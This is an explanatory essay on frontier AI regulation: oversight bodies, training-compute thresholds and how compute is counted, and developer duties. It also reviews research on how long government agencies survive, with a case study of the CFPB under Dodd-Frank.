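# Oversight bodies, compute thresholds and developer duties for frontier AI: which designs get enacted and which last

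## What oversight bodies, compute thresholds and developer duties are

Frontier AI regulation is the laws and policies that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first major American measure, in October 2023, and President Trump later revoked it. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

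A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. This group changes every few months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, and most of them had successors by December. A law therefore has to describe the models it covers rather than name them. The laws use different terms, which do not cover the same models: "dual-use foundation models" in Executive Order 14110, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the AI Act, and "frontier models" in SB 53.

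Whatever the wording, a regime for frontier AI has to settle who oversees the developers, which developers it covers, and what they must do.

### Who oversees

An oversight body is a public organisation that tests models, receives reports, makes rules or enforces them. The lightest version is an institute that works by agreement with developers. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, which evaluates models to inform policymakers. According to Sexton, it also carries out deeper, voluntary checks with some developers.

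An office inside an existing department can have much more power. New York's RAISE Act creates one in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office will receive incident reports, keep disclosure statements on the owners of large developers, and write regulations. The office itself can fine developers only 1,000 dollars a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The state attorney general pursues the larger penalties, which are up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for later ones.

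The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the strongest example so far. Under its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission can act through the office to demand information, evaluate models itself, request measures up to recalling a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

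An independent agency is outside the ordinary government departments. Lawmakers give it insulation, meaning features that shield it from political control, such as fixed terms for its leaders, a board instead of a single head, or its own funding source.

The government can also license private firms to check developers, in which case the public body mostly supervises these auditors. An independent auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a developer keeps to its legal duties or to its own safety framework (the developer's written account of how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, argues that outsiders are more numerous and more varied in background than any in-house team can be, and that they lack commercial ties to the developer. A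 licensed auditor paid by the developer it checks is only partly free of such ties.

### Who is covered

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. American banking law sets one at 250 billion dollars of assets. For frontier AI, lawmakers have mainly used or proposed thresholds based on training compute, training cost, the developer's revenue, and the model's measured capability.

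Compute, capability and number of users become known at different times, which limits the duties each can trigger. A developer estimates compute before training, if only for its own budget. Capability can be measured only once the model exists, and the number of users, which the AI Act also takes into account, only after release. A duty governing how a developer handles training data can therefore hardly depend on a capability test that the developer runs after training.

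Revenue is easy to check, but it measures the size of the company, and a small company can build a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and advise against relying on company size alone. SB 53 uses revenue only to assign extra duties to developers already covered by a compute threshold. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. Only a *large* frontier developer, with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

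Whether a law joins two tests with "or" or "and" makes a large difference to which models it covers as technology improves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces a change from "or" to "and" in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024, so it would have covered more and more cheap models as training methods improved. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* costing more than $100 million to train, so it would have excluded more and more models above the compute threshold as computing got cheaper.

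Under the AI Act's consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk.

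Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They say it roughly tracks capability, costs little to calculate, and can be checked by outsiders such as the cloud company that rents out the chips. It also tracks spending, so a compute threshold leaves most small firms alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that no one should decide whether a model is safe enough from its compute, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. There is dispute over how well a fixed threshold can do even the filtering as training methods improve.

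### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations *per second*. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip runs at 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week.

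For a language model, the usual estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, does the same calculation in an appendix by tripling the number of operations needed to process the tokens. The calculation leaves out attention, a part of the computation that typically made up less than 10% of the total in the models the paper covered.

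Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient worked example because Meta published both numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the total Meta reports. It is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under the two state laws. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% error margin, and an error of that size would not move this model across either threshold.

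"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters in the formula. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, the formula therefore gives a tenth of the figure it would give for an ordinary model of the same size on the same text.

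A developer can also calculate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

It is harder to decide which compute belongs in the total. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that follows the main run. The European Commission also counts the compute spent on generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller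 one. The last of these is a sizeable exclusion. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. Their argument is weaker now that developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

### What developers must do

A developer duty is a legal requirement on the company that trains a model. The mildest is disclosure. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons. The developer largely decides what the framework promises, but the law requires it to comply with the framework and bans false statements about having done so.

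Incident-reporting rules require developers to tell the government what went wrong. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both states when lives are in imminent danger. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The European Commission reads the AI Act as covering serious security breaches of that kind without that condition. Incidents may also go unreported. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance in other fields, even where reporting is compulsory.

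A testing duty specifies work the developer must do. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised methods and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess risk and summarise the results, but lets them choose the method. An audit duty adds an outside check. SB 53 also stops short of an audit duty, since it requires developers to explain how they use third parties but sets no standard for what those parties must examine.

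The strictest duty is approval before release, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an official agrees. New medicines usually need such approval, but none of these three laws requires it for models. The Commission can seek a recall only after a model is on the market.

### Who can undo a rule

The same duty can rest on quite different legal foundations, and the foundation determines who is able to remove it.

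| Legal form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The US president | Any later president; Congress, in many cases; a court |
| Agency regulation (US) | An agency, under powers from a statute | The agency, by repeating the procedure; Congress; a court |
| Statute | A legislature | The same legislature; a court; for a state law, also Congress |
| Delegated act (EU) | The European Commission | Parliament or Council, before it takes effect; later, a new act, new legislation or a court |

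An executive order is the quickest legal instrument to issue and to revoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* follows one such order through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton dropped the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama dropped it again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

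An American agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it issues, amends or repeals a regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). This makes existing regulations harder to undo. But an agency can generally withdraw a finished rule without a comment period if the Federal Register has not yet published it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. A rule that an outgoing administration completes in its last days may therefore have little more protection than an executive order.

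Statutes are harder to pass and harder to remove than regulations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that several arguments that might persuade a court to strike down a regulation can't be used against a statute. State statutes, however, can be overridden by federal law, which is called preemption. The difficulty of passing a statute also makes it slow to update. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

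The delegated act is the EU's answer to that problem. It lets the Commission change specified details of a law, including the 10^25 figure, without a new law. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults national experts, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Either can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also take the power away altogether. Changes outside those details need full legislation, such as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. (The AI Act is formally a "regulation", but in the EU that word means a law binding in every member state, the counterpart of an American statute.)

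### Implemented and durable

Implementation has four stages. A measure is *enacted* when it becomes law, which SB 1047 never did despite passing the legislature. It is *in force* when its duties bind someone. It is *staffed* when the responsible body has people and money for the work, and *used* when officials exercise their powers, for example by demanding a document, opening an investigation or imposing a fine. The gaps between stages can be long. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The RAISE Act was signed a year ago but binds no one until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A body can also work without an enacted measure, as CAISI does when it tests models by agreement.

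A design is durable if it survives changes of government, amendment, court challenges and technical change. Technical change can make a law ineffective without anyone changing its text, if the models that matter no longer meet its threshold. Some laws also have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

Amendment is the hardest of the four to interpret, since it can repair a law as well as weaken it. New York's March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, made before the act took effect, adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. A law counts as durable only against pressures it has faced, so a statute that nobody has challenged in court does not count as durable against legal challenges.

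### New agencies and constraining reforms

Some reforms add an agency to the government, while others constrain firms, professions or existing agencies by taking away power or freedom they already have. SB 53 mostly constrains. Large developers can no longer keep their safety practices to themselves, and their reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which already existed. The creation of CAISI added an organisation without constraining developers, since it can test models but cannot compel a developer to submit one. The RAISE Act does both, creating a new office and imposing new duties.

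The oversight body and the developer duties in such a law can weaken or end separately. A legislature can cut the office's budget, or a governor can appoint a head who does little, while the duties remain in the statute. The duties may then go unenforced, or companies may keep complying because the attorney general can still sue. A legislature can also repeal the duties and leave an office with staff and nothing to enforce.

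## How long government agencies last and what ends them

The bodies that oversee frontier AI are too new to show how long they will last. American federal agencies have a much longer record, and political scientists have counted their closures since the 1970s.

The belief that agencies are almost immortal owes much to Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of the earlier group, about 15%, no longer existed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this comparison misses agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which would count against the claim. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be less secure.

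Lewis worked instead from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which lists terminated agencies in an appendix. Lewis used it to find start and end dates for 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, from cabinet departments down to large offices. The count excludes advisory, multilateral and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had ended. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reports 250 out of 423 from nearly the same data, which is also 59%, so 59% is the better figure.

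### The hazard rate

A share like 59% is hard to interpret because it mixes agencies created in 1947, which had fifty years to close, with agencies created in 1995, which had two. The hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency still open at a given age closes in the next year, avoids this problem. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of closures at each age by the number of agencies that reached that age. Agencies still open when the data end are included up to that point but are not counted as closures.

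Suppose that a government creates 100 agencies in the same year (the numbers are invented):

| Year of life | Open at the start | Close during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 98 | 4 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 94 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 89 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 84 | 5 | 6.0% |
| 6 | 79 | 3 | 3.8% |

Five agencies close in each of years three, four and five, but the hazard rises because fewer agencies remain each year. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival (0.98 × 0.959 × 0.947 and so on) gives a 76% chance of surviving all six years.

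The main statistical model in Lewis's 2002 article covers 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, an average closure rate of about 3.9% a year. In Kaufman's study, 15% of agencies closed over fifty years, or about 0.3% a year. Some of that gap may be real, since Kaufman's agencies were older and did more of the core work of government, but his method also misses short-lived agencies and so understates the closure rate.

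### Political turnover and the dangerous years

To find out what raises the hazard, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model. It makes no assumption about how risk changes with age, and it assumes that each factor multiplies the risk by a constant amount:

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a factor, such as whether the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency began, and each b is the factor's estimated weight. For that factor b is 0.52, and exp(0.52) is about 1.7, so a change of party raises the hazard by roughly two-thirds. The hazard is about twice as high when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, since an agency then has fewer defenders who can block its closure. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the hazard of those that the executive branch set up alone.

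A change of party in the House of Representatives alone made no clear difference. The hazard to an agency was highest when unified control of government passed from one party to the other. The printed coefficients imply that it was then nearly five times the hazard under divided government with no change of party. Lewis puts the increase at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages, but effects in a Cox model multiply.

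Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked how an agency's risk of termination changes with age. Anthony Downs had argued in the 1960s that agencies are most at risk when new and become safer as they gain supporters. Theories of agency design implied the opposite, because the coalition behind a new agency protects it at first but later breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that the risk would rise and then fall.

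In their model, a politician sets up an agency without knowing how often it will bungle its work or act against the politician's wishes. The evidence comes in occasional jolts, such as a scandal or an accident, because routine good work rarely makes the news. The politician adds up the losses so far, subtracts what an average agency of the same age would have caused, and closes the agency the first time that

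losses so far − (average yearly loss × age) > cost of closing + value of waiting

Waiting to close an agency has value because closure is practically irreversible and more time brings more information. Hardly any agency does badly enough in its first months to be closed. The worst agencies reach that point over the following years, so the hazard of closure rises. The agencies that remain are mostly reliable, and many will never reach that point, so the hazard falls again.

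Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones, and found that the hazard rose and then fell. They put the peak at five years in their abstract, but the exact age is less certain than that. When they estimated a separate risk for each year of age, years 2 and 5 were statistically indistinguishable, and the difference between years 1 and 5 was barely significant at the 10% level. When they used smooth curves, the peak fell between 5 and 12 years, and in their conclusion they give 12 as the best estimate.

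*Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018), a later study with stricter rules about what counts as a closure, offers some support. It followed 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. The hazard of closure at ages three to nine was more than three times that of the first three years, and it then dropped back. I trust the general pattern, low risk at first and then several years of higher risk, much more than any single peak year.

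The learning model also predicts fewer closures when closing an agency is politically difficult or expensive. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer under divided government, where a closure takes more bargaining, and fewer in years of large budget deficits. The deficit result fits the model because severance pay, transferred programmes and concessions to the agency's supporters all cost money in the short run, although politicians usually present closures as savings.

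### Whether insulation helps

Politicians who expect to lose power can try to protect an agency from their successors. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president tended to last longer, though the difference was much larger for some features than for others. The estimated chance of surviving fifty years was close to 60% for agencies exempt from the president's budget review, against 20% for others. For agencies whose leaders had fixed terms, it was 35%, against 25% for others. Agencies with a rule limiting how many leaders could come from one party were more than twice as likely to last fifty years as those without one. Creation by statute added 20 to 30 percentage points.

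The fixed-term result is the least secure. It passes only a lenient statistical test and disappears in some of Lewis's alternative models. The groups are also small, with 39 agencies that had the budget exemption and 23 that had a party-balance rule. A fifth feature, exemption from presidential reorganisation plans, seems to have a very large effect, but only one such agency ever ended. Presidents also lost the power to reorganise agencies this way in the 1980s.

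A board also does not insulate an agency by itself. A commission whose members serve at the president's pleasure is slow to make decisions, as committees are, but is not protected from the president. Once Lewis controlled for fixed terms and party balance, agencies run by a board or commission were about a third as likely to survive fifty years as those run by a single head.

Lewis argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. The article assumes this link because no measure of policy works across hundreds of agencies. Another explanation is that agencies with strong supporters in Congress may get both a protective structure and a long life. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency does and for whether government was divided when it was created, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

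Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the same idea to a harder test. They took 63 federal bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936, all of which began in the same economic crisis under the same party. Sixteen were still alive in 2007. Design mattered here as well, but its effect depended on age. For a body headed by a board or commission, their fuller model multiplies the hazard by

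exp(3.447 − 1.851 × ln t)

where t is the body's age in years. That is almost 9 at age two, 1 at about six and a half, and roughly one-eighth at age twenty. With only 63 bodies the exact multiples are very uncertain. Independence from any larger department followed the same pattern, harmful at first and protective after about five and a half years.

Their results on distance from the president are less useful because they depend on how one measures distance. On a five-point scale, distance raised the risk of termination early on and lowered it after about four years. On a yes-or-no measure, it lowered the risk at first and raised it after about 14 years.

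The New Deal bodies also complicate the link between political turnover and agency closures. A Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of the bodies that closed, although Democrats had created all of them. Several were relief organisations for the unemployed, and their work ran out as the Depression ended.

Studies disagree about whether sunset clauses shorten an agency's life. Boin and colleagues detected no effect on the New Deal bodies, some of which outlived their official end dates. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues studied 142 independent agencies and found that a sunset clause or similar limit roughly tripled the hazard of termination. I lean towards the second study because it is larger and covers agencies created over a much longer period.

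Boin and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for flexibility, because no fixed structure suits an agency at every age. The later study offers little support for this advice. It found that agencies were more likely to close if they changed their mission in the same year as a relevant change in the law or in the two years before it, and less likely to close if they changed it afterwards. Early changes may be a symptom of trouble rather than a cause, but there is no sign that changing mission before Congress acts protects an agency.

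### Agencies that opponents help to design

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) gives a reason not to treat survival as success. Moe agrees that the winning side tries to lock in its policy with fixed terms, detailed statutes and independence. But passing a law in the United States normally takes compromise, so the losing side also has a say in the agency's structure. Opponents who cannot stop an agency ask for one that will work badly, with split authority, slow procedures, and many openings for courts and hostile politicians to intervene. Supporters accept these features because they would otherwise get no agency at all.

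The 1972 law that created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's cases, made it invite outsiders to draft safety standards before it could write its own, which slowed it badly. In Lewis's data the same commission is a well-insulated agency, with fixed terms for commissioners and an exemption from ordinary budget review, and it still exists. Firms have little reason to spend effort on closing a regulator that can do them little harm, so some of the long-lived agencies in the data may be ones whose opponents got most of what they wanted.

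### Britain, programmes and referendums

The American results on party turnover do not hold in Britain, although they ought to be stronger there because one party usually controls Parliament and can close an agency far more easily. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed 723 British arm's-length agencies, public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, from 1985 to 2008. How far the current government's policies were from those of the founding government had no effect on the risk of closure. Right-wing governments closed more agencies than left-wing ones, whoever had created them. More agencies closed when public debt was high, the opposite of the American finding on deficits.

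Regulators lasted longer than other agencies, as they do in the United States, where Lewis estimated that regulators had a 48% chance of surviving fifty years and other agencies 25%. Greasley and Hanretty explain this by arguing that a government that closes a regulator undermines its own promise to investors and the public to keep the rules stable. Their example is the Food Standards Agency, which Labour set up in 2000 after a decade of food scares. In 2010 a new government considered abolishing the agency but kept it, removing its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what it claimed to be. When horse meat was found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

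The British null result on turnover is weak evidence that handovers don't matter, despite the number of agencies studied, because power changed hands between the parties only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997. The study's yearly measure of policy distance, based on budget speeches, does add some variation.

An agency's work often continues after the agency is closed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation, and Lewis notes that such transfers are usual. The survival of policies therefore has to be studied separately from the survival of agencies. Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) found that politics also affects the survival of federal domestic programmes. A programme was in more danger the more the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress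 that enacted it.

The best evidence that enactment itself has a lasting effect comes from Zach Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy*, which compares proposals that narrowly won state referendums with proposals that narrowly lost. Whether a proposal lands just above or just below 50% is close to chance, so the two groups should be alike except for the result. The comparison therefore avoids the selection problem in the agency studies. A narrow win raised the chance that the policy was in force decades later by more than 40 percentage points. This also means that narrowly defeated policies mostly did not come back in another form, as they might have if public opinion eventually decided the matter. The result may apply less to agencies, because they need money every year, while a rule that voters approve can stay in force unnoticed for decades.

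### What counts as the end of an agency

All of these estimates depend on what counts as the end of an agency. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. By this rule, the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four earlier narcotics agencies, even though it gave supporters of drug enforcement a stronger agency. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues object that such rules produce too many births and deaths. For example, the National Archives became part of another agency in 1949 under a new name. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, but they treat it as the old one because it kept the same leader, building and staff.

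The average hazards differ a good deal between the American datasets:

| Population | Agencies | Ended | Agency-years | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | 423 | 251 | 6,477 | 3.9% |
| New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 63 | 47 | 1,854 | 2.5% |
| Independent federal agencies, 1933–2011 | 142 | 74 | 5,091 | 1.5% |

The table's closure rates for federal agencies differ by a factor of more than two, so quoting a single rate means choosing among them. The rows differ in the populations they cover as well as in their definitions, and the table can't show how much of the gap comes from each. For instance, the last row leaves out bureaus inside cabinet departments and includes a few agencies that were already old in 1933.

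The British study deliberately defines the end of an agency broadly, counting mergers, splits and even some changes of name. Its argument is about reputation, and a new name is a sign to outsiders that their old assumptions about the agency may no longer hold. The definition is reasonable for that purpose, but it overstates the risk that inspections will stop. It can also understate that risk, since the Food Standards Agency counts as a survivor throughout even though it lost part of its job.

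### Removal power and the 2026 budget

Lewis's estimates for fixed terms come from decades when the law protected those terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar a president from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. The Court narrowed that ruling in 2020 by striking down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, and the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, put the 1935 precedent before the Court. In September 2025, before hearing the case, the Court let the dismissal take effect, as it had done for members of other commissions.

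A fixed term gives little protection if the president can cut it short at will. A party-balance rule is also weaker, because a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. This may matter less for an agency's survival than it seems, because the evidence that fixed terms help agencies last was already weak. It matters more for what the agency does while it is open. Creation by statute still protects an agency, because a president who can replace its leaders needs Congress to repeal the law that created it.

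The fiscal year 2026 budget tested that last protection under the conditions Lewis found most dangerous, with a new president and one party in control of both chambers. The Trump administration proposed eliminating a long list of agencies, but Congress rejected most of these proposals and kept funding agencies such as the National Endowment for the Arts and the Legal Services Corporation. One budget is a small sample, but it fits the older finding that agencies with supporters in Congress are hard to close by law.

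Closing agencies in practice proved easier than abolishing them by law. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development and moved its remaining work to the State Department, although Congress had not abolished the agency. Carpenter and Lewis had excluded agencies that existed only in law from their analysis, partly because such cases were rare. A new study could not safely exclude them, and would have to record staff and spending as well as legal existence.

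### What carries over to AI bodies

The finding that applies best to AI bodies is that a statute helps an agency survive. A statutory basis halves the hazard of termination in Lewis's data, and van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that a weak legal basis raises it among independent agencies, though Boin and colleagues found no significant effect in the New Deal group. A statute on AI is as hard to repeal as any other, but CAISI has none of its own. Small size may also put AI bodies at risk. The quarter of independent agencies with the smallest budgets had more than three times the hazard of the others.

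If new agencies are fairly safe for two or three years and then enter their most dangerous period, we would expect the AI bodies to have survived so far whether or not their designs are any good. Under the learning model, Carpenter and Lewis expect the danger to peak sooner where politicians can easily see an agency's failures, and later where they can't. An office that handles public incident reports may therefore reach its most dangerous period early. An institute that evaluates models in private could go many years before anyone outside knows whether it does the job well.

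Regulators outlast other agencies in both countries, but this finding doesn't apply to the several AI bodies that test and advise without regulating anyone. It fits the EU's AI Office better, although that office is part of the European Commission, and no study here includes a body of that kind. The studies also don't cover American state agencies, such as the new office in New York.

Even a perfect match would leave too few cases. Suppose five AI bodies each have a hazard of 3.9% a year, the highest average in the table above. The chance that all five survive three years is 0.961^15, or about 55%. At 1.5% a year, the lowest average, it is about 80%. Three years without a closure would therefore be only weak evidence for the lowest rate over the highest. The five outcomes would not be independent either, because a single election or AI disaster could change the prospects of all five bodies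 at once.

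## The Dodd-Frank Act: a new agency, a size threshold and duties on banks

The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, created a regulator for consumer finance, set a threshold of $50 billion in assets above which banks faced stricter supervision, and gave banks new duties, including stress tests. We can therefore compare how an agency fares with how other parts of the same law fare, which statistics on hundreds of agencies can't show. The same Congress passed all three parts, and they had many of the same opponents. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill.

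### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over 18 existing consumer laws from other regulators. It can write rules, examine lenders and take them to court. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007, headed by a commission like the one that runs the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress instead gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It also let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, without an annual vote. The cap was 12% of the Fed's operating expenses, according to Sidley's *US Supreme Court Rejects Existential Threat to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024).

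On paper, this design strongly insulated the bureau from political pressure, and opponents attacked it at once. In 2011, 44 Republican senators pledged to block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the director with a board and put the bureau on an ordinary annual budget. The bureau had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013.

In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from dismissal but left the bureau's outside funding in place. A debt-relief law firm that had refused a demand for documents argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. Five of the nine justices agreed that Congress could not protect a single director with this much power from dismissal. They stressed that the design was unusual and said that the five-year term and the outside funding made the problem worse.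 Seven justices held that the rest of the law could stand, so the bureau kept working under a director whom the president could dismiss at will.

Presidents of both parties soon used that power. President Biden obtained the Republican director's resignation on his first day in office in 2021, and President Trump dismissed Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. Chopra's five-year term was due to end in October 2026.

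The agency's funding survived a separate legal challenge. Payday lenders argued that Congress must vote on an agency's money periodically, and a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Seven justices held that Congress need only pass a law that names a source of money and a purpose for it.

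But neither case dealt with a weakness in the bureau's funding. The bureau receives the amount its director judges "reasonably necessary", so a director can choose to ask for less. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, requested nothing for one quarter in 2018 and ran the bureau on its reserves. The arrangement protected the bureau from Congress but not from the president, who controlled the director after 2020.

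Russell Vought, whom Trump made acting director in February 2025, went much further and told staff to stop work. In April the bureau sent layoff notices to about 1,400 people, which would have left roughly 200, according to KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026). The employees' union sued, and a federal judge in Washington froze the layoffs. Later that year the administration argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money, because the law refers to the Fed's "earnings" and the Fed was operating at a loss. The same judge rejected that argument in December 2025, and Vought requested the money. In March 2026 a second judge, in California, ordered the bureau to keep requesting it. The administration appealed in May, according to The MortgagePoint's *CFPB Plans Return-to-Office Recall as Legal and Funding Battles Intensify* (2026).

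Congress made its own cut in July 2025, lowering the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's expenses. It used a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Republicans had first tried to set the cap at zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this went beyond what such a bill may do. The agency's funding, though set outside the annual budget, was therefore less protected than the rest of the statute, where most changes would need 60 votes in the Senate.

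In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the freeze on layoffs at the CFPB and left the trial judge to examine a newer plan (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). The judge then approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026). In September a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination by 13 votes to 11.

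Many employees left without waiting for the courts. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a review that Congress's audit office published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bureau lost 679 people, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026. The newer layoff plan would cut 1,152 positions, or 67%. These figures imply that the bureau started with about 1,700 staff, had a little over 1,000 in July, and would have under 600 if the plan goes ahead.

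The bureau's work has shrunk much more than its staff. It closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Before adopting its new priorities, it started between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year; it has started one since. It also ended 16 orders against companies in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

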